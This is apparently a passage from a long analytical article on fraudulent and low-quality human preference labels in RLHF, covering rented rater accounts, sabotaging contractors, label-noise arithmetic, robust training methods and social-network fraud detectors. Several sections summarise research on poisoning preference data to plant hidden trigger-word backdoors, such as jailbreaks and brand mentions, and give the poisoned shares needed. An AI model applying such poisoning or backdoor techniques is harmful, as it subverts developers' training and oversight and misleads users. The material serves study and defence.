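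Scale's own documents describe the spam, which is fairly strong evidence that the problem existed. The figure of 800 is one former manager's recollection, and Landymore does not give the total number of workers, so we can't calculate a rate. Scale's spokesperson said that Inc.'s story was full of inaccuracies and that the company had safeguards to remove spam "before anything goes to customers". Both accounts could be partly right, because Scale could have received a great deal of spam and filtered out most of it, although the former manager said there weren't enough people to track the spammers down.

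Scale's staff also used crude methods. According to Inc., memos and guidelines called for rejecting or removing contributors from countries including Egypt, Pakistan, Kenya and Venezuela. All six of the people who later applied to work for Tudor lived in Kenya.

"Spammer" is a loose word because it can cover both people who paste in gibberish without judging anything and people who lack the required degree but may have tried hard and given an honest opinion of their own. That opinion may be of little use to a client who wanted a physicist, but a company that counts both groups as spammers will overestimate the amount of careless work and may miss the simpler remedy of checking degrees.

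The documents mostly describe bad writing. A supervisor can recognise gibberish at a glance, but not a random choice between two answers. Spam may therefore be at least as common in preference data as in written work without causing a similar scandal. Nobody has published the evidence that would settle this.

According to *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026), contractors have lost their jobs for using AI to complete tasks, and Mercor, which supplies contractors to OpenAI, says it immediately removes anyone it confirms has done so.

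### Saboteurs and insiders

One of the contractors Cox interviewed gave bad labels for a different reason. This person, who had worked on models for various AI companies, sometimes deliberately chose the worst answers to sabotage the training, and at other times would "pay zero attention to the results and choose randomly." The contractor had felt guilty about this sort of work at first, and was not sure the sabotage made much difference, because hundreds of other people were rating too.

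Cox granted the contractor anonymity and nobody has compared the story with the labels, so it rests on one person's word about their own conduct. It still shows how a rater could produce directed labels without an outside client, a rented account or false identity documents.

The contractor's two methods take very different amounts of effort. Anyone can choose at random without reading, but to pick the worst answer reliably, a saboteur must read and judge the answers about as carefully as an honest rater would. The worst-answer labels therefore contain a real judgment, with the preference reversed. A contractor who is tired of the work has little reason to keep making that effort, which may limit how much of this sabotage one person does. The account also shows that the same person can produce both careless and directed labels, perhaps on the same day.

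Fake raters can also get in with help from someone who works for the supplier. Forbes reported that a lead manager at Mercor, who handled the company's work for Anthropic, had recruited their own brother and father as "experts". Former employees said the manager then sent the two hundreds of thousands of dollars in bonuses. Someone reported the manager after it emerged that contractors on several projects had been paid more than Mercor billed Anthropic. Mercor fired the manager and recovered the money. Forbes's sources said Anthropic had not known about the incident.

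That was payment fraud, and it is little evidence of the quality of any labels. It does show a weakness in identity checks, since a real father and brother could pass them under their own names. A discrepancy in the payments exposed the scheme.

### How common are fake preference labels?

No one appears to have published a figure for the share of preference labels that are fake. The companies that supply these labels compete to sell reliable human judgment, so they have little reason to publish one.

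The nearest figure comes from Kled, an American company that pays people to upload photos, videos and other files for AI training, which is different work from rating. Kled suspended its service in Nigeria in May 2026, and Enengedi's *US Data Firm Blacklists Nigeria* reports that the company blamed duplicate files, manipulated content and falsified identity documents. Kled's founder, Avi Patel, said that 94.2% of a sample of 10 million Nigerian uploads were fraudulent, according to MEXC.

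Patel gave this figure while defending the decision to lock out 25,000 users, some of whom feared for their unpaid balances. Even if it is accurate, it is a share of uploads, not of people. Ten million uploads from 25,000 users would average 400 each, and a small group of very active cheats could have supplied most of them. The figure also isn't direct evidence about raters.

The difference between counting people and counting labels would matter for raters too. Suppose a project has 1,000 rater accounts, and 30 of them belong to people who click at random. If everyone gives 100 labels, 3% of the labels are fake. But because random clicking is quick, those 30 accounts might give 300 labels each while the others still give 100. They would then supply 9,000 of the project's 106,000 labels, or about 8.5%. A company that closed all 30 accounts could truthfully report that it had removed 3% of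 its raters, even if it kept the fake labels they had already supplied.

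## How do raters paid for labels differ from workers paid for upvotes?

A person who likes a page for 15 cents and a rater who clicks at random are both paid for opinions they never formed, but the arrangements they work under have little else in common.

| | Worker paid for upvotes | Rater paid for labels |
|---|---|---|
| Who pays | An outside client | The AI company, usually through a supplier |
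| Whom a fake misleads | The target site and its visitors | The AI company, and often the supplier |
| Required outcome | Whatever the client ordered | None |
| Who chooses the item | The client | The company or supplier |
| How the payer checks the work | Proof that the click happened | Test items, comparison with other raters, review |
| What an account costs or earns | About 11 cents to buy a new YouTube account in 2016 | $70 to buy and $35 an hour in earnings, according to a seller |
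| How long the account must last | Until the vote has counted | As long as there is work |
| What the misled party can observe | Accounts, targets and times | Identity documents, labels, working time and sometimes the screen |

### Who pays and who gets misled

Facebook could delete the likes that Héder's client ordered, but it could not withhold the workers' pay, because the money came from someone else. An AI company controls the money, directly or through a supplier, so it can set conditions before a rater earns anything. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports that Mercor offered a writer named Katya a job that required a contract, a background check and monitoring software on her computer, and she signed at once. A social network could hardly require the same of everyone who likes a post.

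A label supplier loses business if a client discovers bad labels, but until then it earns money on them, much as a job site takes its fee on paid upvotes. A supplier can also mislead the AI company without any rater lying. *The Meta-Scale AI Partnership*, a critical blog post, cites an investigation by the media organisation Africa Uncensored into people Scale AI had recruited as "AI tutors". Thousands of these highly qualified workers reportedly sat idle for months while others did the work for minimal wages. If so, a client who paid for expertise may not have received it, even if every worker used their own name and tried hard.

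### Checking a click and checking a judgment

A client who buys an upvote wants an action that leaves evidence, such as a higher vote total or a link the worker sends to their profile. An AI company that pays for a label wants a judgment, but the click that records it looks the same whether or not the rater read the answers.

Liu and colleagues treat this as a principal–agent problem, in which one party pays another for effort it cannot see. They consider two ways a company can check a rater's work, either by comparing the labels with an expert's or by seeing whether the rater answers consistently. Either check produces only a noisy pass or fail, and the company must decide how much of the rater's pay should depend on it.

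*Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions (2025)* describes the rater's side of the bargain with a short formula:

U = G(w) − E(θ)

Here w is the payment, G(w) is what that payment is worth to the rater, θ is the quality of work the rater chooses, and E(θ) is the effort it takes. The payment depends on the rater's results on gold questions. A rater who follows this formula works only as carefully as the pay makes worthwhile, and may change their behaviour when the company adds more gold questions, so the company is partly measuring how raters respond to being tested.

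A labeling company can also watch its raters work. Popular AI reports that Outlier's raters may face screen monitoring as well as identity checks, which gives the company far more information than Facebook has about a hired worker. Scale AI responded to noyb's complaints about this monitoring by saying that it discloses its practices and that contributors agree to them. Regulators have not found any wrongdoing. *Sfruttati e sorvegliati* (Ciraolo, 2026) describes a report that also accuses Outlier of passing workers' data to third parties without their consent.

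Even a complete screen recording would not show what the rater did away from the screen. Two answers might stay open for a minute while the rater looks out of the window or asks a chatbot on a phone. The AI company may know even less if its supplier keeps the recordings and passes on only the labels.

### Why upvotes converge and labels need not

A client who wants 200 upvotes on a post can choose accounts of different ages in different countries and spread the votes over a week, but all 200 accounts must vote for the same post.

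Each Facebook user can like a page only once, so a seller of likes needs many accounts to raise one page's total. New accounts are hard to obtain and keep, so the seller tends to reuse the same ones for different clients. Facebook's detector, described in *CopyCatch* (Beutel, Xu and colleagues, 2013), therefore searches for groups of users who liked the same pages at around the same times. For example, a group's likes for one page might all arrive on Monday morning and those for another on Thursday night. The software does not have to decide whether any single like is sincere, which is useful because Facebook had no reliable record of which likes were genuine.

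Suppose a seller has 1,000 accounts and 50 clients who each want 500 likes on one page. The accounts must produce 25,000 likes, so each one likes 25 of the 50 pages on average. That is half of all possible links between the accounts and the pages, which would be extraordinary among 1,000 strangers.

The seller might try to hide this by having the accounts like famous singers as well. *FRAUDAR* (Hooi, Song and colleagues, 2016) presents a detection method that this camouflage cannot weaken. The method scores a group of accounts and pages by the links inside the group, relative to the group's size, so adding links to singers outside the group doesn't lower its score. In Twitter data from 2009, the method found a block of 4,031 by 4,313 accounts in which 68% of the possible follower links existed. Most of the accounts it detected had posted messages showing that they used follower-buying services.

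A seller can still escape detection by using more accounts. If the seller in the example had 100,000 accounts, only one in four would need to like anything, and 0.5% of the possible links would exist. *HoloScope (2017)* makes this point about fraud in general, noting that sellers with enough accounts or internet addresses can serve all their customers while keeping the links sparse. Workers hired individually have a similar advantage, because each brings an account that the client may use only once. The only remaining sign of fraud is a rise in support for one item, which can also happen honestly.

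A rater who works only for the pay has no item to promote. The company or its supplier chooses the prompts and answers, and the rater earns the same for preferring A as for preferring B, as long as the labels look acceptable. Two careless raters might label 100 items each with none in common. A search for a shared target would find nothing, because they don't need one.

Agreement is also weaker evidence of fraud among raters. It is suspicious when 200 accounts with little else in common all upvote an obscure post, but a company wants careful raters to agree that a correct answer is better than a wrong one. A detector that flagged raters simply for agreeing would flag many of the best ones.

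Rater accounts run by the same person may share a device or a working schedule, or give matching answers when the company happens to send them the same items. The company can look for these links, but it can't count on the accounts having a common goal.

### What another account is worth

People who fake labels for money have to consider how long an account will last. A simple model gives the expected gain from obtaining another one:

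gain = (earnings per week × expected weeks before removal) − price − labour

Labour here means the worker's effort, including the other work they could have done. The same calculation applies to a bought YouTube account, but the numbers are very different. Clients in Héder's catalogue offered about 11 cents for a like or upvote, which is roughly the price of an account, so a single like covers the purchase. If YouTube closes the account the following week but leaves the like in place, the client has lost almost nothing.

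The rater account in AlgorithmWatch's investigation cost more than 600 times as much. The $70 price and the $35 hourly rate are only a seller's claims, but the hourly rate is plausible for some work. AFP (2025) found that Outlier listed jobs for experts in fields such as biology, Malay and computer coding in Spanish at $30 to $50 an hour.

Suppose the seller's figures were true and the account offered ten hours of work a week, which would pay $350. Suppose also that the effort of working carefully is as bad for the worker as losing $50 a week, that the effort of working carelessly is as bad as losing $10, and that the site removes careful workers' accounts in 5% of weeks and careless workers' accounts in 50%. Assuming the worker is still paid for the week the account closes, and counting that week, the account lasts 20 weeks on average with careful work and two weeks with careless work.

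The careful worker expects to gain $7,000 − $70 − $1,000, or $5,930. The careless worker expects $700 − $70 − $20, or $610. The removal rates and effort costs are invented, but the example shows how someone with a false identity can have a strong reason to give good labels. Victor, the Kenyan who wanted to work on Tudor's account, made a similar point when he blamed suspensions on poor work.

This incentive disappears if good work does not keep the account open. If every account lasted two weeks regardless of the quality of the work, a worker would gain more from careless work ($610) than from careful work ($530). Rating work can end that quickly. Katya's first Mercor project stopped two days after she started, and a supervisor announced its cancellation a few days later. *Impact of Remotasks' Closure on Kenyan Workers* (Okinyi, 2024) collects interviews with people who lost their accounts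 in that closure. An account can also stay open and earn nothing. Victor said his Canadian account had no tasks that week, which suggests another reason for wanting several accounts.

Cheap replacement accounts also weaken the incentive to work carefully. At the same removal rates of 5% and 50%, if workers can buy a new account for $70 whenever one closes, the careful worker averages $296.50 a week after effort and replacement costs, while the careless worker averages $305. In this example, careful work pays better only if a replacement costs more than about $89. Better identity checks, or anything else that makes accounts harder to replace, could therefore improve even the labels from rented accounts that get through.

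The worker's share of the pay also matters, since someone who gives the account's owner more than half of it loses less if the account is removed. The reason for removal matters too. If Outlier blocked Mugo's 40 accounts because it had detected false identities, better labels would not have saved them. Companies can't assume that the risk of removal will make workers on rented accounts label well, but they shouldn't assume that the labels are bad either.

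### If the labels are good, does the account matter?

One could reasonably object that a company is paying for labels, so it shouldn't matter who provides them. If a skilled person in Nairobi gives excellent labels through a Canadian account, the model still learns from excellent labels, and the only harm is that someone broke a rule about who may work.

This is largely right for some tasks. Katya's second Mercor project involved judging a chatbot's tone and how well it followed instructions, in conversations with people who seemed to be in Malaysia and Vietnam and practising their English. Katya did not need to be Malaysian or Vietnamese to take part. If a company neither asks for a particular background nor uses it later, a false country on the account may not harm the label.

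Once the company uses that information, the harm can be hard to notice. For example, it might compare the preferences of Canadian and Kenyan raters to decide whether they need different chatbots. If Kenyans were working on many of the Canadian accounts, the two groups would seem more alike than they are, and the company would reach the wrong conclusion even if every label were thoughtful.

For difficult work, a company trusts a label partly because of the qualification on the rater's account. But the person using a rented account may know more chemistry than its owner, or much less. Gold questions would expose someone who can't balance an equation, but they are less likely to expose someone who prefers a fluent explanation with a subtle mistake, unless the company has written a test containing that mistake.

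Sharing an account can breach confidentiality even when the labels are good. Contractors on the OpenAI project in Cox's earlier article read prompts from real ChatGPT users, and some of those prompts may be private. If a contractor who signed a confidentiality agreement rents out the account, a stranger who hasn't signed one reads those prompts. AlgorithmWatch asked Outlier whether account sharing could give malicious people access to sensitive material, and the company did not answer directly.

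Delivery and taxi apps have a similar problem. Fortune (2025) reported that a watchdog group, TTP, had found Facebook groups offering driver accounts for Uber and DoorDash, including one called "Doordash & Uber Account For Rent And Sell Group". A driver who rents an account may drive safely, but the company has only checked the record of the person who rented it out.

Good labels also lose some of their value when one person gives them several times. Suppose that 73% of careful raters prefer draft A of the two condolence letters. Four independent raters would all choose B only about 0.5% of the time (0.27⁴). If one careful person controls all four accounts and gives the same answer on each, all four will choose B 27% of the time. The company would be about 50 times as likely to see unanimous support for B, even though the person judged the drafts honestly.

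### The workers who marked email "not spam"

One documented trade combines the two kinds of work. In early 2020, Yeung and colleagues found 65 campaigns that paid microtask workers to mark emails as "not spam". They knew of no earlier research identifying such jobs on the smaller microtask sites. Email providers can use these reports to train their spam filters, so the clients were paying for labels that might become training data.

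In 97% of the campaigns, the worker entered an email address on a form. The form then gave instructions, such as the subject lines to look for. The client presumably sent those emails to the address, although the researchers do not describe that step. The worker found them and marked them as not spam. Some workers may have had to watch for several emails. In another 3% of the campaigns, workers signed up for lists of discounts or deals and made sure the emails reached their inboxes.

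The campaigns mainly targeted Gmail, with 77% requiring workers to use it and another 6% encouraging it. The average campaign offered 271.5 tasks at 26 cents each, with an estimated time of 6.3 minutes. A campaign of average size and pay would have cost about $71 before fees. Orders for likes, shares and similar activity paid less, averaging 16 cents a task.

The campaigns also disappeared quickly. Each appeared in an average of 4.2 daily checks, compared with 13.7 for all campaigns. Workers may have filled the orders fast, but the researchers could not tell why any particular campaign had disappeared. They also did not measure whether the reports changed a filter. The low price shows that clients thought the votes were worth buying, but that is weaker evidence of an effect than seeing an email reach more inboxes because of them.

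Spammers had already cast false votes without hiring anyone. *Spam or ham?* (Ramachandran, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2011) studied four months of votes at a large email provider and found that spammers were using software to vote "not spam" on their own messages from hijacked accounts. The false votes caused the filter to treat spam as legitimate, so the computers sending it could continue for longer. By grouping accounts, the study identified 1.1 million that the spammers might have hijacked, with a false-positive rate of 0.17%.

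Bursztein (2018) writes in *Attacks against machine learning* that advanced spammer groups regularly reported huge numbers of spam emails as "not spam" to mislead Gmail's filter, with at least four large attempts between late November 2017 and early 2018. Bursztein recommends limiting how much of the training data can come from a small group of users. An attacker then needs more accounts, but a microtask site can supply hundreds of people who already have one. Bursztein also suggests testing each new filter on a fixed set of known emails before release, which could reveal damage even if every false vote came from a different person.

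The "not spam" jobs were much more like paid upvotes than rating work, except in how the result was used. An outside client paid for the jobs, chose the emails and dictated the answer, so the workers were selling directed labels. The email provider received the false reports but hadn't hired anyone. Because the workers had to report on the client's emails, the provider could look for groups of accounts that marked the same messages as "not spam".

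Influencing a chatbot through paid raters would be harder than paying workers to report emails. Anyone with a Gmail account can report an email, and a spammer can send the worker the right one. Rating companies choose both the raters and the items they label. Suppose a project has 100,000 comparisons, of which 50 involve the client's product, and each rater labels 100 at random. A hired rater would see an average of 0.05 relevant items, so the client would need to hire 20 raters to expect one useful label. A website where anyone can vote on chatbot answers doesn't have this protection.

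The client could give a broader instruction, such as always choosing the answer that sounds more confident. Hired raters could then apply it to a large share of their items, whichever ones the company assigned. They would no longer converge on a single item, but their labels would lean towards the same trait. The labels of honest raters who like confident answers would lean the same way.

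## Which kinds of fake label do most harm to a model?

A hundred labels from raters who always favour the same kind of answer harm a model more than a hundred from raters who click at random.

### Coin tosses, reversals and blocks

Suppose that a share p of honest raters prefer answer A to answer B, and that a share e of all labels is fake. Honest labels for A then make up (1 − e)p of the total, and how much the fake labels add to A's share depends on how the fake raters choose.

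Raters who toss a coin add e/2 to A's share of the labels, because half of their labels go to A. Saboteurs, like the contractor who told Cox about deliberately picking the worst answers, choose A only when they think B is better, so they add e(1 − p). A block of accounts that always picks B adds nothing. The table gives the results when 20% of the labels are fake.

| What the fake raters do | Share of all labels for A | If p = 0.75 | If p = 0.55 | Share of fakes that reverses a 55% preference |
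|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toss a coin | (1 − e)p + e/2 | 0.70 | 0.54 | None |
| Pick the answer they think is worse | (1 − e)p + e(1 − p) | 0.65 | 0.53 | More than 50% |
| Always pick B | (1 − e)p | 0.60 | 0.44 | More than 9.1% |

Random labels pull the result towards one half but cannot reverse it. Saboteurs can reverse it only if they outnumber the honest raters. A block reverses it once its share of the labels, e, is greater than 1 − 1/(2p), where p is the share of honest raters who prefer the winning response. That threshold is a third of the labels for a 75% preference but only 9.1% for a 55% preference.

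Fake labels shrink the gap between a reward model's scores proportionally more than they shrink these percentages. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a 75% preference corresponds to a gap of 1.10 between the scores of A and B. The gap falls to 0.85 with coin tosses, 0.62 with saboteurs and 0.41 with a block.

For ordinary preference data, it is plausible that a rater picks the better response with probability 0.75. Two independent raters would then agree 62.5% of the time. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) cites a close figure, 63% agreement between researchers and raters, for HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public set of preference labels. But that average covers both obvious choices and near-ties, and a small block of fake labels can reverse the near-ties.

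The formulas describe averages and assume that the fake labels are spread evenly over the items. In HH-RLHF, one person labelled each pair, so no pair has a majority to overturn, and the reward model instead learns from many similar pairs. If the fakes are concentrated on one subject, e may be close to 1 for that subject but close to 0 for the whole dataset.

The same person can belong to different rows of the table in different projects. A bored rater who always clicks the left-hand answer gives random labels if the software shuffles the answers, but becomes part of a block favouring the newer model if the software always puts that model's answer on the left.

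An honest person with many accounts also acts as a block. If one careful rater supplies 20% of the labels on a pair with p = 0.75 and prefers B, A gets 60% of the labels, the same as if a fraudster had ordered those votes for B. These errors partly cancel over many unrelated pairs, but a consistent preference, such as for long answers, would push the labels the same way each time.

### What random errors do to a trained model

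Researchers usually imitate bad labels by flipping them, or swapping the recorded winner and loser. A coin toss agrees with an honest rater half the time, so a dataset with 20% coin-toss labels is equivalent to one with 10% flipped labels. An experiment that flips 30% of labels at random therefore represents a project in which 60% of the labels come from people who choose at random without reading.

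Reward models can remain fairly accurate despite such errors. Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, flipped 30% of the labels in four public datasets and trained reward models of different sizes on each. The models kept between 79% and 95% of their best accuracy, measured by how often they scored the preferred answer higher. Their confidence fell more, with predicted probabilities moving towards one half. The coin-toss formula predicts this, since random errors weaken a preference without reversing it.

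Much of the damage therefore doesn't show up in accuracy. When Wu flipped 10% of the labels in HH-RLHF, accuracy fell by only 0.9 percentage points. Wu also measured the average gap between the scores of the preferred and rejected answers. This gap halved when about 16% of the labels were flipped for a small model and 33% for a larger one. For a pair with p = 0.75, the formulas predict that the gap halves at 23%, between the two measurements.

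Wu then used the damaged reward models to choose the best of up to 64 answers to each of 200 prompts, and scored the choices with a reward model trained on the original labels. With half the labels flipped, the choices were no better than random picks. The damaged model's own scores still rose as the number of answers increased, so a company watching those scores would have thought the selection was working.

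The effect on a finished chatbot depends on the training method. *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (Gao, Alon and Metzler, 2024) tested label errors in direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the chatbot directly on the pairs. The researchers treated a large reward model's choices as correct and added errors to them. Below 30% errors, another ten percentage points of errors lowered the trained model's win rate against the model it started from by less than ten points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. At 45% errors, the rate a project would have if nine labels in ten were random and the rest correct, the trained model still won more than half of the comparisons.

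Training with a separate reward model did worse in *Two Minds Better Than One* (2025). A chatbot trained with a clean reward model had a win rate of 74.3%, against 48.7% for one whose reward model was trained on labels of which 30% were flipped. The second chatbot's answers started getting worse late in training. A chatbot trained to earn high scores tends to find the answers that the reward model scores too high, so errors that hardly affect an accuracy test can matter a great deal when training the chatbot.

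Random errors can also be diluted with more data. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), noise changed 33.6% of 300,000 labels, and performance still followed the same trend as with clean labels, though slightly less closely. Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, derive an upper limit on the error of a simplified model, which is proportional to:

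(1 / (1 − 2ε)) × √(d/n)

Here ε is the share of flipped labels, d is the number of adjustable values in the model, and n is the number of labels. To keep this limit constant as ε rises, n has to grow by a factor of 1/(1 − 2ε)². If 20% of the labels are coin tosses, ε is 0.1 and the company needs about 56% more labels. If 60% are coin tosses, it needs more than six times as many. Extra labels are expensive, and they don't solve the problem if there is a block among the raters, because a larger dataset from the same raters contains the same bias.

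### Errors on close calls

Random labels do the least harm to what a model learns about preferences that most people share. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) replaced some or all of the training labels with random ones and tested the resulting reward models on RewardBench, a standard test. The models scored 0.804 with 25% random labels, 0.757 with 50% and 0.532 with 100%. Guessing would score about 0.5. Scores on safety questions held up well, while scores on reasoning and difficult conversations fell further.

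Wu compared label errors on easy and hard pairs. Flipping the labels on the hardest 30% of pairs, where preferences were weakest, nearly destroyed the reward model's signal, while flipping the easiest 30% left most of it intact. In the smaller model, the hard flips reversed 40% of the reward model's preferences and the easy flips reversed 23%. Flipping half of all labels at random reversed 44%, only slightly more than the hard flips.

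Gao and colleagues seem to have found the opposite. They tried three kinds of error, including one that was more common on close pairs, and found no significant difference between them at the same overall error rate. This is probably because the labels on their close pairs were at worst random, whereas Wu reversed every pair in the chosen group. If so, a careless rater who guesses on the hard items does much less harm than a group that consistently gets them wrong.

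### Small amounts of poisoned data

A few fake labels can do a lot of harm if they all target one kind of prompt. Rando and Tramèr (2023), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, simulated a malicious rater who wanted a chatbot to behave safely unless a prompt contained a secret word. Poisoning 0.5% of the training data, about 212 conversations, reduced one reward model's accuracy at preferring safe answers from 73% to 42.5% on prompts with the word. Accuracy on ordinary prompts stayed at about 74%, so a routine test would not have revealed the attack.

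This fits the arithmetic above. The fake labels were a tiny share of the dataset, but they were the only labels on prompts containing the secret word, so e was 1 for those prompts and 0 for the rest.

Changing the finished chatbot was much harder. An attacker had to poison about 5% of the data before the secret word worked reliably, or 3% if the attack covered a single harmful topic. Rando and Tramèr thought that 5% might be impractical. They had also made the attack easier by assuming that nobody checked the labels and that the developer used the same prompts in both stages of training.

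Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonBench*, poisoned 3% of a preference dataset to make chatbots mention a brand or a political subject when a certain phrase appeared. Across the 22 models they tested, the average increase in mentions ranged from less than one percentage point to about 82, and larger models were not consistently safer. Without the phrase, most models' behaviour changed by less than 2%. In a second attack, poisoning 5% of the data made models less helpful when the phrase appeared, but had less effect on their honesty.

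Fu and colleagues also varied the poisoned share from 0.01% to 5%. Each additional percentage point multiplied the number of mentions by roughly the same factor.

DPO may be easier to poison than the two-stage method. *SAFER* (2025) cites work by Pathmanathan and colleagues in which poisoning 0.5% of the data was enough to plant a hidden behaviour through DPO. The experiments differ in other ways, so the method may not explain the whole gap between 0.5% and 5%. In *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026), poisoning 10% of the pairs taught two models to criticise AI unprompted when the subject came up. The models learned this only partially, and their scores on an ordinary benchmark improved, which would have hidden the problem.

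These attackers could change prompts or answers as well as labels. A rater who only picks between two supplied answers has less power, though members of the public who write their own prompts and rate the replies may have more.

*Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* (Kusaka, Saito and colleagues, 2025) studied a rater who could change only the labels. It showed mathematically that fewer, well-chosen flips can often have the same effect as a larger, cruder attack. The reduction in flips is greatest when the reward model describes answers with few features relative to the number of labels, because many labels then carry overlapping information.

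But their attacker can see the whole dataset and choose any label in it, whereas a real rater sees only the items the company assigns. Someone who controlled 40 accounts would see more of them, which is another reason to worry about groups.

Larger datasets offer some protection. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) cites a theoretical result that the number of poisoned pairs an attacker must add grows in proportion to the size of the dataset. It also proves that the minimum number of labels an attacker must flip rises with the size of the change they want to make to the training. Both results suggest that a lone rater in a large project can do little. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) cites a proof by Kleine Buening and colleagues that a single rater can steer a model by misreporting preferences,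 but the proof concerns only whether this is possible, and one rater among thousands would normally have a small effect.

### Can training correct for fake labels?

A company could leave the fake labels in and use one of the many training methods designed to tolerate them. *PORT* (2026) describes several that treat each label as only probably correct, discard doubtful pairs or give unusual pairs less weight.

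The method of Ray Chowdhury and colleagues, called robust DPO, shows the idea most clearly. Training normally minimises a loss, a number that is high when the model's predictions fit the labels badly. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the corrected version:

corrected loss = [(1 − ε) × (loss for the label as recorded) − ε × (loss for the opposite label)] / (1 − 2ε)

The correction subtracts the average effect of random flips. If a share q of the labels favours A, training with the corrected loss is on average like training on labels of which a share (q − ε)/(1 − 2ε) favours A. In the example with 20% coin tosses, q is 0.70 and ε is 0.1, so the result is 0.60/0.80, or 0.75, which is exactly the honest preference.

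Now suppose the 20% are a block that always picks B, on a pair where 55% of honest raters prefer A. Only 44% of the labels favour A. With ε still at 0.1, the correction gives 0.34/0.80, or 42.5%, which is further from the true 55% than the uncorrected figure. The correction assumes that random errors pulled the result towards one half, so it moves every result away from one half. Here, that increases the majority for B that the block created.

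The company also has to estimate ε. *The Hitchhiker's Guide* suggests that 5% to 20% covers most real data, but PORT cites estimates of 20% to 40%, and *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) puts HH-RLHF at 39%. At 39%, the correction would multiply every deviation from one half by about 4.5, including any that a block had caused. At 50%, the formula divides by zero because the labels contain no information to recover.

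Experiments confirm that protection against random label errors offers little protection against errors chosen by an attacker. Fu and colleagues measured how much poisoned data lowered the quality that the attacker was targeting. The average drop was 30.0 points with ordinary DPO and 28.6 with robust DPO. IPO, which was not designed for noisy labels, limited the drop to 22.7 points but changed the model's normal behaviour more.

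Some newer methods allow for errors that aren't uniform. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, let the chance of a flip depend on the features of each item. *PLC-DPO* (2026) separates flipped pairs from those that contain no useful preference. *Learning Where It Matters* (2026) tested a method on labels altered to favour shorter answers, and the method did better than other noise-resistant ones, so training can sometimes cope with a shared bias. However, favouring shorter answers is a simple bias that a company can easily measure, and in other cases it may not know what to look for.

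Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences*, give the example of a rater who always favours one model's answers, whatever their quality. Their proof allows the error rate to depend on whether the first or the second answer is truly better, but not on what the answers contain. It therefore doesn't cover a block of raters who favour confident answers, because they make errors when the more confident answer is worse.

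Raters can bias preference data without committing fraud. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) that stressful working conditions could shift many raters' preferences in the same direction. They have not yet tested this, but their statistical argument applies to any shared influence. Independent errors around the true preference average out as the company collects more labels, but a shift in one direction does not. If raters' errors are linked, each extra label also adds less information.

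Yang, Xu and Lai (2026) make the most direct attempt to resist flips chosen by an attacker, in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*. Their method removes the pairs whose labels could move the training furthest if flipped, without trying to identify which labels are fake. To test it, they flipped 30% of 160,000 training labels and measured how far the result strayed from a model trained on clean labels. They describe this as a severe test, not an estimate of real attacks. When the attacker had flipped the most influential pairs, the method cut this distance from 0.155 to 0.018. Against an attacker who chose flips to reach a particular goal, the best version cut it by only 9.3% compared with a similar method that kept all the pairs.

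The company must also set an upper limit on the number of flipped labels. If the limit is too low, the mathematical guarantee no longer holds, and if it is too high, the company throws away honest work. In tests with fewer flipped labels, the defence sometimes did more harm than the attack.

### Which fraud to look for first

The formulas also give the harm per fake label. With a share e of fakes, coin tosses reduce the support for A by e(p − ½), saboteurs by twice as much, and a block by ep. A label from the block therefore does three times as much harm as a coin toss at p = 0.75, and 11 times as much at p = 0.55. Coin tosses would have to be that many times more common to reduce the support for A by the same amount, and even then they could not reverse the result.

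A company should look first for groups of accounts whose ratings lean the same way on the same kinds of item. The group might be one person with many accounts, raters following a client's instructions, or raters who copy the same chatbot and so repeat its mistakes. The company should give extra attention to near-ties and to subjects that few raters cover, because a small group can sway the results in both.

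Careless raters do the next most harm. They may well be the most common kind, and they take money for work they haven't done. But a company can estimate how many extra labels it needs to make up for them, and the robust methods work best on errors like theirs. A lone saboteur does twice as much harm per label as a careless rater, but has to read the answers and supplies only a small part of a large dataset. A saboteur who can concentrate on one subject or write the prompts can do more harm.

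A skilled worker on a rented account may do the least harm. This worker's labels add ep′ to the total for A, where p′ is the share of people with the worker's actual background who prefer A. If background doesn't affect the preference, p′ is close to p and the labels are about as good as honest ones, but if it does, many workers from one other country would shift the result in the same direction.

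## Which account and timing checks carry over from social platforms?

Groups of accounts biased in the same direction can harm a model most, and social networks have spent years learning to find such groups. Their software compares the pages that accounts like, their IP addresses, their registration details and the order of their clicks. A labelling company can collect some of the same information about its raters, as well as some that Facebook has never had.

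### Same target or same address, at the same time

*Uncovering Large Groups of Active Malicious Accounts in Online Social Networks* (Cao, Yang and colleagues, 2014) describes SynchroTrap, a detector that ran at Facebook and Instagram for over ten months. One case that motivated it involved 450 accounts that promoted diet pills. Over a week, they uploaded spam photos at about the same times from a few internet addresses. A comparison group of 450 ordinary accounts uploaded photos at scattered times from many addresses.

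SynchroTrap reduces each action to a user, a time and one feature that a campaign's organiser would struggle to vary. The feature is either the target, such as the page that the user likes, or the user's internet address. Two actions match if they have the same feature and happen within a set time of each other, such as an hour. The software then compares two accounts over a longer period, such as a week:

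similarity = matched actions ÷ all distinct actions by the two accounts

If two accounts each perform ten actions and eight of them match, they have 12 distinct actions between them, so their similarity is 8/12, or 0.67. The software groups accounts that are similar enough. An account needs to resemble only one member to join a group, so two accounts can end up together because each resembles a third.

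In August 2013, the software found 1,156 campaigns and more than two million accounts. Facebook's security staff inspected random samples of the accounts.

| Action | Feature compared | Campaigns | Accounts | Share of sample confirmed as malicious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liking a page | The page | 201 | 730,000 | 99.0% |
| Following someone on Instagram | The account followed | 531 | 589,000 | 99.7% |
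| Installing an app | The app | 74 | 164,000 | 100% |
| Uploading a photo | Internet address | 29 | 120,000 | 100% |
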